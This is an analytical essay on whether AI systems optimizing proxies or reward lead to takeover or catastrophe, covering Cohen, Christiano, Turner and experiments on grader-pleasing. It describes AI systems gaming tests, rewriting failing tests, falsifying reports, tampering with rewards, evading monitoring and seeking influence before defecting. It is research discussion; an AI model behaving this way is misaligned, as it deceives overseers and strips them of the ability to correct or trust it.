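Cohen also argues that training can favour agents that aim for reward. Suppose an agent keeps encountering unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use its early attempts to find out what brings reward and then pursue that. Once the agent has learned this strategy where it is necessary, it may try the same strategy elsewhere. This seems plausible for such varied training, although Cohen accepts that a chess program can earn superhuman rewards just by trying to win. The researcher Alex Turner disputes the more general inference that agents trained on reward will aim for it.

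Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more if AI reaches human-level generality by 2070, using estimates that deliberately favour survival. Most of these estimates are personal judgments about future laws, developers and agents, so the figure adds little to the argument.

### Can training alone produce a takeover?

No training run has ever included an AI system taking control so completely that people could no longer stop it. As with Exploit B, the reward for such a takeover therefore can't have made it more likely. Training might reward a failed attempt or the takeover of a simulated company. That would strengthen the behaviour involved, but the reward still wouldn't come from a real, successful takeover.

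Training can, however, produce traits that lead to a takeover. A system might learn to avoid monitoring, collect passwords and work around restrictions because each brought a reward in some training environment. Language models' training data also includes detailed accounts of coups and frauds, which the models could imitate. In principle, these behaviors could combine into a takeover that no system planned.

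A system acting on habit, without a plan, seems unlikely to carry out a takeover, because that would require many steps against people who respond. If habit gives the system a 90% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, it has about a 0.5% chance of getting them all right. The steps wouldn't be independent, though, and many copies of the system could try. The system could also recover from some mistakes, much as the CoinRun agent got past obstacles. But its ability to recover would have to carry over to a situation unlike any in training.

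*Take Goodhart Seriously* explicitly tries to locate the dangerous optimization in training. It models stronger optimization as concentrating on parameter settings with ever higher proxy scores. To argue that this leads to a loss of control, it adds instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find it useful to survive, gain resources and protect their goals. Settings that make a system hard to modify or switch off would then score higher, so training would favour them.

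That follows only if resisting control raised the score during training. If nobody interferes with the system in its training episodes, resistance doesn't raise the score. Resistance may benefit the system after deployment, but then the system itself has to foresee that benefit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* predicts that training will produce long-term planning and awareness of the system's own situation, so its case for catastrophe also seems to depend on runtime optimization.

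### What the runtime version has to add

With a planner, the absence of takeovers from training no longer matters, because a planner can choose an action for its predicted result. But to apply the argument to a trained system, we have to add three premises:

- **The system has a learned objective that diverges from the designers' purpose.** It must also last long enough to guide the whole plan. The coding agent might aim to keep passes on record for years, for example.
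- **Its planning is strong enough to find routes that training never rewarded.** The agent would have to work out who could correct the record and how to stop them.
- **It has the means to act.** It needs access to suitable systems and the ability to overcome people's resistance.

Trained systems can already search for solutions to unfamiliar problems, but no experiment described so far has found a lasting objective inside one. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains how training could produce such an objective. A policy that seeks influence, like Mallen and Shlegeris's schemers, would score well in training to gain influence. It could behave well for years and change only when people could no longer recover, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack.

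Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking policies would be. He gives a counting argument like the one for schemers, but points out that training changes a policy gradually, so it may acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. This version of the argument doesn't need a flawed reward. Developers use good scores as evidence of good motives, and an influence-seeking policy makes that evidence unreliable.

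The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain. The paper's agent knows the true environment and chooses the policy

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{o}\rho^{*}(o\mid\pi)\,\hat r(o)$$

where ρ*(o | π) is the probability that policy π leads to outcome o, and r̂ is a fixed proxy reward. The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two baselines. A robot with a randomly chosen policy will probably just fall over, which leaves the world about as good as it is now. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward could rearrange the world into something almost worthless. A catastrophe is an expected result below some threshold V† between these two levels.

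To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward r*:

$$I(r^{*};\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here p is the best chance that a capable agent has of producing any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best proxy that contains no information about r*. The second factor, a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. If identifying one takes a terabyte and p is one in a million, the proxy must contain roughly a million terabytes, because the designers must in effect supply alternatives for every safe outcome that is unattainable.

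The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. An extension lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The independence assumption is demanding, since people's values follow patterns that a system can learn. The paper also proves that an agent that stays close enough to harmless policies can improve on the present, even with an imperfect proxy.

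The paper's example of a coding agent shows what having the means could involve. The agent maintains software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. This risks a huge blackout even if the agent never tries to take over. But the theorem covers only agents that maximize such a reward, and the paper leaves open when trained systems with frozen parameters are safe.

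### Controllers built by selection

Manheim connects the two kinds of optimization by describing mesa-optimizers as control systems that a selection system builds. Selection can discard a bad candidate with little consequence, but once the finished system acts in the world, its mistakes have side effects that choosing another candidate won't undo. The system may also be unable to revise the parameters it received, which makes a sudden change in circumstances especially dangerous.

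Selection can fail by building a system with the wrong goals, and the system can fail at the goals it has. Manheim tentatively suggests three cases:

- A **mesa-superoptimizer** finds ways around the less sophisticated model behind the selection process. This includes the classic stories of runaway superintelligence.
- A **mesa-suboptimizer** uses a simpler model than the selection process did, and runs into a Goodhart failure that the selection process could have avoided.
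- A **mesa-transoptimizer** has different goals or a different model of the world, much like an employee whose interests differ from the employer's.

Further selection can help if the damage is not too great. For example, developers can use data from self-driving cars to improve the next version, which Manheim thinks plausibly reduces misalignment. In a takeover, selection would explain how the system acquired a harmful objective, and control would explain why nobody could try again.

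### Pushing a proxy to its maximum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result that is not specific to training or planning. They describe the world by a list of attributes, and people prefer more of each. Limited resources force tradeoffs between attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy counts only some of the attributes. A robot changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

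If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum in the final state.
2. The robot can reduce it slightly, which frees resources and leaves the proxy unchanged.
3. It can use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts.
4. This raises the proxy, so the proxy was not at its maximum after all.

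Their example is a service that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that none can fall below 0 and that the proxy adds up only revenue and engagement quality. One possible path, with starting values chosen for illustration, is:

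| | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first and then does more harm than it did good.

The main theorem assumes a condition called compactness, which roughly means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state stays feasible and true utility stays above a given level. Under this condition, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

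Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't imply that anything gets worse. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so true utility is x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility is about 4.25. Compactness holds wherever the world started, but utility has fallen from 6 if it started with 3 of each and risen from 4 if it started with 2 of each.

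The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, and proxies can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires every best possible state to keep at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never gives the best result, though the result may still be better than the present. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, fully optimizing the proxy leads to a state worse than the present.

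Actual Balance is plausible if the omitted feature is something like human survival. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it states directly that losing the feature would make things worse. The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that something pushes the proxy all the way to its maximum. Neth points out that the results concern only the long run and don't show how quickly things would get worse.

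Training doesn't meet this assumption, because it searches over parameters rather than states of the world and uses only the situations in its data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* itself lists three reasons training misses the optimum: the network can't represent every policy, the data are only a sample of the real world, and the learning algorithm stops early or gets stuck. Even perfect training on simulated tasks would leave most of the world unchanged.

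A planner comes closer to the maximum over all feasible states, because it can keep changing the world. But it chooses only among the plans it compares and relies on its own predictions of their results, so it would need enormous power to get near that maximum. Its proxy may also have a highest possible value, whereas the theorem assumes that more is always better. Once the server records a pass, the coding agent can't improve that result by using more resources. But an agent that wants the record to stay intact for years could always add another safeguard, which is why long-term aims matter so much in Cohen's argument.

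So neither process meets the theorem's assumption exactly. Either could still be dangerous, since a planner could cause a catastrophe long before it reached any maximum.

### Losing control gradually

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the optimizer as a black box, so their model could also describe a whole economy that keeps adjusting itself to a measure. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes such a scenario. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, but much less well for preventing crime. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so measurable goals increasingly determine what happens.

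In this scenario, companies raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures. Advisers persuade investors that their money is doing good when it isn't. For a while, people notice these problems and improve the measures. Eventually the task becomes too complex for them, so they leave it to AI systems that also pursue measurable targets.

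This could happen without any system intending or predicting it. Suppose many cities use AI systems to run their police forces, and every year they all copy the system from the city with the fewest complaints. Some systems happen to make complaining harder, which makes them more likely to be copied. If each year's selection deterred another 2% of the remaining complaints, about half would be missing after 34 years.

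Each small loss of control really happens, improves a measured result and makes similar losses more likely in the next round, so the objection that training never rewarded a takeover doesn't apply here. The selection acts on effects that are absent from a training sandbox, such as changes in what regulators know. Developers could add to this selection by training on deployment data, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where the recommender changed its users.

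The result may be irreversible even if no single step looks like a takeover. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees doing work that people have delegated to them. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems together could prevent them from reversing the change.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this scenario is likely enough to worry about, because selection on real results is slow, people can see many of those results, and rival companies and political parties have reasons to expose one another's failures. Neth suggests stopping the optimization as soon as true utility starts to fall, which would prevent much of the harm if people noticed the decline and could still stop. In Christiano's scenario, they may be unable to do either, because the systems distort the information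 that would reveal the decline and a country that slows down falls behind the others. The risk therefore depends largely on whether people keep independent ways of finding out how things are going.

How bad the result would be is also debatable. Christiano expects people to become richer for a while, and expects reasonable disagreement about whether the AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. He thinks the systems would probably plan, by predicting how people will react and searching for whatever persuades them, which would speed up the process. But the gradual scenario could happen without planning, so evidence that trained systems don't plan wouldn't rule it out.

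The versions of the argument rely on different optimizers and different additional premises:

| Version | What does the optimizing | Proxy | Extra premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover through learned habits | Training-time selection | Training reward | Habits carry over to new situations and happen to combine into a long, successful sequence |
| Planner with a scorer from its designers | Runtime search | Scorer | The search reaches catastrophic states that the scorer overrates, and the planner can act on real systems |
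| Agent that learns from its reward | Runtime planning and learning | Reward signal, as the agent understands it | The agent keeps learning, can test what its reward means, plans far ahead and can overpower people |
| Planner with a learned objective | Training builds the planner, which then searches at runtime | Learned objective | The objective diverges and lasts, the planning finds new routes, and the system has the means to act |
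| Influence-seeking policy | Training keeps the policy, which then plans at runtime | Good scores as evidence of good motives | Training finds such a policy and doesn't remove it, and people can't recover when it changes its behaviour |
| Proxy at its maximum | Any process that can get there | Fixed measure that omits something valuable | The process comes close to the maximum over all feasible states, and losing what the proxy omits is catastrophic |
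| Gradual loss of control | Repeated selection after deployment, with or without planning | Measurable targets such as profit | People don't notice the decline or can't stop it before it becomes irreversible |

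## Must an agent that plans exploit its own evaluations?

An agent that plans does not have to exploit its own evaluations. It has a reason to exploit them if it aims for a high rating. A planner that aims for something in the world has no such reason, but it can still choose a plan it overrates, and this becomes more likely as it compares more plans.

Turner made two relevant arguments in 2022, one about training and one about runtime planning. The first is that training a policy on reward does not imply that it will aim for reward. The second is a warning against building agents that aim to score well with a grader, meaning any procedure that rates plans. Both bear on the case for catastrophe, because Cohen's agent aims for its reward and Yudkowsky's aims for high values of a utility function.

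### What reward does to a policy

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner points out that in policy-gradient training, the reward determines how strongly an update reinforces an action, as it did for the coding agent's five attempts. The policy doesn't have to receive, predict or represent the reward. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" because it strengthens the computations that led to it.

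Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot recognize the trash and pick it up. Later the robot works out what the button does. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it the aim of pressing the button. If it aims to clear away trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because it would clear away less trash if it kept pressing the button.

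Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce such agents, since evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet people don't generally aim for fitness. Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies it. For example, if an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward.

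Some theorems guarantee that a learning method ends with a policy that maximizes reward. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, the method eventually produces a policy of traveling there to take it. But Turner points out that real agents don't explore this thoroughly, and an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

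These arguments refute the view that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers by definition. Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio expressed this view in a workshop talk citing Cohen and colleagues, although a commenter suspected that Bengio meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward. The arguments don't rule out reward optimizers. If an agent already acts for the sake of reward, training can strengthen that motive, and Turner acknowledged that a wide range of tasks might reinforce it repeatedly.

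### Planners and networks that adapt to reward

In 2023, Turner added a note saying the essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't use a model of the environment to plan. Critics think this leaves out the most important systems, and one pointed to AlphaZero. With unlimited time, its tree search would reach the end of every possible game, where the rules give the true result, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. The critic therefore sees the network as a way to save time in a system that optimizes reward. Such programs will sacrifice pieces or territory to make a win more certain, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

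Turner replied that the program relies mostly on learned evaluations, so it may aim for something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning. In Go, winning and earning the reward are the same event, so the program's play can't show which one it aims for. The attacks on KataGo support Turner's point about reliance on learned evaluations, since even ten million simulations per move did not remove the effect of the network's errors.

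Whether a planner gains from tampering with its reward device also depends on how it uses the device. If it predicts what the device will output in the future and chooses the plan with the highest output, it gains from tampering. If it instead uses the device as it is now to rate the futures it predicts, a future in which someone has tampered with the device gets no extra credit. AlphaZero works in the second way, applying the rules of the game to the positions it predicts. An agent of this kind can still exploit mistakes in its current ratings.

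Another objection is that model-free training can produce a policy that pursues reward at runtime. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, the network keeps pulling the left one. Now suppose developers use the same method to train a network that remembers its past rewards, and they sometimes switch which lever gives the reward during training. With its parameters fixed, this network might pull the unrewarded lever five times after a switch and then change to the other.

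This is a good reason not to infer a policy's aims from the algorithm that trained it. But the second network isn't necessarily a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward.

### Specification gaming and reward optimization

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether reward hacking by language models had refuted the 2022 essay. That December, he answered that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected test results into a program. In reward optimization, the AI tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner considers nearly all the observed cases to be specification gaming, and cites the rarity of reward tampering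 in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as evidence.

Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed *Reward is not the optimization target*, agrees that nobody should assume reward optimization by definition. But he counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of software tests as a real example of reward-seeking. The behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether he is right, because rewriting a failing test, the coding agent's Exploit A, looks the same whether the agent aims for reward, aims for a pass or acts from habit.

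A model's written reasoning may not help either. If the model writes that an action will bring a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating text about AI from its training data. It may also be pursuing the reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that reward could become an agent's main aim only early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. But language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. They are also trained on text that describes clever AIs as pursuing reward, and may come to act that way. Turner thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

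He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to meet three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, the system prefers a higher reward signal without task completion to task completion without a higher signal. It does so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
2. The preference comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
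3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns rewards.

A second prediction is about what causes the behaviour. To support it, the result would also have to hold for a model that had never read about AI, or persist after stereotypes about misbehaving AI were removed. An analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also support it.

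The third condition makes the test stricter than the 2022 definition. A model that ignored its user and wrote whatever its grader openly rewarded would choose reward over the task, but it wouldn't count unless it also interfered with the reward. Turner's prediction could therefore be correct even if models came to care mainly about pleasing graders.

### Experiments on reward as a motive

To measure how much a model tries to please its grader, Højmark and colleagues gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. They first tested this method on three models that they had trained to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method always correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, it suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly preferred the grader to users,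 which the researchers attribute to that model's weak training.

They then measured preferences at four stages of o3's training, all before any safety training. The documents described conflicts between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so training hadn't simply made it more responsive to whatever the documents said. In another test, the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed. Here too, its willingness to falsify them depended on its beliefs about the grader much more at the late stage than at the early stage.

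One transcript, which the researchers picked by hand, shows almost exactly the choice that Turner describes. A user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that a grader would reward even ones, and the model explicitly chose to satisfy the grader instead of the user. Across the researchers' tests aimed at reward-seeking, the early and late models acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of cases, well below Turner's 70%. The late model broke its promises 87% of the time, but that doesn't meet Turner's test either, because breaking the promise was how it completed the task.

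Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. When that preference conflicted with users' preference, GPT-5.5 recognized the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. This doesn't show what it would do if it didn't suspect a test, so the researchers changed models' beliefs through training documents instead.

Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside a model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily hacked environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed its representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The model seems to use this representation to earn reward, but the result doesn't show whether it values reward for its own sake.

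*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to explore when training should favour reasoning about reward. The basic idea is simple. Suppose a model reasons about reward in a share p of its attempts. These attempts succeed with probability s_R, and the others with probability s_L. If each success earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

$$J=p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L$$

If p depends on a parameter z through the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the gradient that training follows is

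$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p)(s_R-s_L)$$

If attempts that reason about reward succeed as often as attempts that don't, the gradient is zero, which fits Turner's claim that selection for reward needn't favour a reward motive. If reasoning about reward succeeds more often, training makes it more common, but slowly while it is rare. With an advantage of 20 percentage points, the gradient at p = 0.5 is about 250 times as large as at p = 0.001.

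In the full toy model, both approaches also improve with practice, and progress in one environment carries over to others. More varied training then favours reward-seeking, even from a very low starting share. This result assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. The post proposes experiments to check these assumptions. One commenter pointed out that reasoning about reward uses resources, so training might not favour it if the model needs the task-specific skills anyway.

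### The mother and the two children

Even if training doesn't make reward a policy's aim, designers could build a planner that aims for high ratings. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Turner and Garrett Baker argue against building one, using a story about a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can choose between two ways of changing him.

An "evaluation-child" wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, so he imagines how she would judge each plan and picks the one with the highest rating. A "value-child" wants to work hard and behave well.

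At first, the two children behave alike. Then the evaluation-child realizes that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near him, so he starts spending time around the teacher instead of working. As he becomes more intelligent, he studies how his mother judges plans and looks for larger errors. Perhaps some series of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The value-child has no reason to look for such scribbles, because they wouldn't help him work hard.

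The story is meant to show that wanting good ratings for hard work is quite different from wanting to work hard. Turner calls the first motive grader optimization. The term applies to an agent's aim at runtime, so rating an agent during training doesn't count. Choosing the best-sounding of five plans doesn't count either, as long as the agent's aim is to carry out a good plan and not to find one that sounds as good as possible.

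A grader optimizer can exploit its grader without tampering with anything. Suppose an agent is meant to make diamonds, and its grader calculates what a group of wise people would conclude about a plan if they thought about it for 5,000 years. Among the enormous number of long plans, some would confuse the imagined people so badly that they reported a huge number of diamonds. An agent that searched all plans for the highest rating would choose one of these. The optimizer's curse is strongest in this case because the agent selects for errors across all possible plans.

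According to Turner, the same thing would happen with goals as simple as planting flowers, because the agent exploits the grader and not the goal. In a companion essay, Turner was 95% confident that people won't train a grader that is secure against agents as intelligent as those it judges. An exception is a grader that approves only specific plans its designers wrote down. It has no errors for an agent to exploit, but it would also reject any good plan the designers hadn't thought of.

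Many proposals for safe AI look for an objective that is safe to maximize, then try to train an agent to maximize it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), Turner calls the robust grading that this requires "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He would instead use reward to build good motives directly. The main dispute is whether robust grading is unnecessary.

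### What can go wrong with the value-child

The value-child can make serious mistakes. In one reader's example, he reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him work harder, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but argued that the value-child doesn't seek out such errors and would want to avoid them if he knew about them.

Critics also asked how the mother could be sure of giving him the right values. She might raise an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, so he takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. He isn't trying to impress anyone, but he chooses plans by slightly wrong values, so his plans will tend to serve those values rather than hers. Turner conceded in a comment that "if you give value-child bad values, he will kill you".

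He doesn't think every imperfection is fatal, though. A highly capable agent with a decent person's present values might do about as well as one with the values that person would hold after ideal reflection. That seems plausible for some imperfections, but nobody knows how to tell in advance which ones are harmless.

A third objection is that the two children may plan in much the same way. Turner sketched a program for an agent that acts on its values. A critic noted that the program repeatedly modifies a plan and keeps the changes that rate higher, as a grader optimizer would. The planner's formula given earlier, arg max U(P(s, a)), could describe either child. The children differ in which plans they compare and in whether they would spend effort looking for plans whose only merit is a high rating. If the value-child compares enough plans, he may choose one of that kind without looking for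 it.

### Diamonds and liemonds

In a 2023 online discussion, two participants debated whether a powerful system's evaluations must withstand a deliberate search for their flaws. They imagined an agent that learns to make diamonds. Its value function, which estimates how good a situation is, recognizes ordinary diamonds correctly. But it would also count "liemonds" as diamonds. Liemonds are an imaginary material that is much easier to produce and didn't occur in training.

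One participant argued that the agent's own planner acts as the adversary. A search for the highest value will sooner or later find liemonds, since they offer a far higher total. Intelligent agents think of new ways to satisfy their values. For example, someone who values saving lives might think of freezing people's heads so that computers can run their minds later, although nothing like this happened when the person acquired that value.

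The other participant saw the planner as a tool that the agent uses to answer particular questions. If the agent asks how people make diamonds, the answers will lead to diamonds. It would be led to liemonds only if it asked how to get the highest possible output from its value function, and its training gives it no reason to ask that. The agent also chooses what to think about, so if it knows that its judgment has flaws, it can avoid methods that produce plans designed to impress it.

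They agreed that an agent is optimizing its value function if it always takes the action for which a tree search predicts the highest value. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether advanced agents will work this way.

Some existing planners exploit errors in their own evaluations, which is how Bakshi and Bose's robot arm ended up in a corner that its evaluation rated too highly. Language models that reason in text may be closer to planners that avoid this, because they can choose which options to consider and how long to think about each. But if developers put such a model inside a loop that keeps its highest-scoring answers, the whole system selects for the scorer's errors, whatever the model's goals are.

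### How wide a search is too wide?

Suppose one in a million of the plans an agent might consider would fool its evaluations, and the agent would rate each of these above every honest plan. If it draws plans at random and chooses the highest-rated one, it will be fooled whenever the sample contains such a plan. The arithmetic is the same as for a rare exploit in training, so the risk is about 0.001% for ten plans but over 99.99% for ten million. This calculation doesn't depend on the agent's motive, so a wide enough search can fool a value-child too.

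An agent's motive can still affect what share of the plans it considers exploit errors in its evaluations. An agent that uses methods that have worked before may rarely consider such a plan, and it can check a suspicious one before acting on it. A grader optimizer, which aims only for a high rating, has no reason to check. It also has a reason to search near plans with suspiciously high ratings, which can uncover errors much faster than random sampling.

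For the coding agent, the question is whether it would use Exploit B, altering the record on the company's results server. That depends on what its planning aims at:

| The agent's aim | Effect of altering the record | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A high rating from a grader that reads the record | Raises the rating | The agent looks for any way to fool the grader |
| A recorded pass | Achieves the aim | The agent pursues the wrong aim without misjudging anything |
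| Working software, with a lack of error reports as evidence | Achieves nothing | A wide search finds a plan that hides errors, and the agent mistakes the result for working software |

Turner's advice addresses the first risk. An agent with the third aim would want to discover its mistake, so tests on a separate machine could lead it to repair the software. An agent that aims for a recorded pass could know that the software was broken and still have no reason to restore the record.
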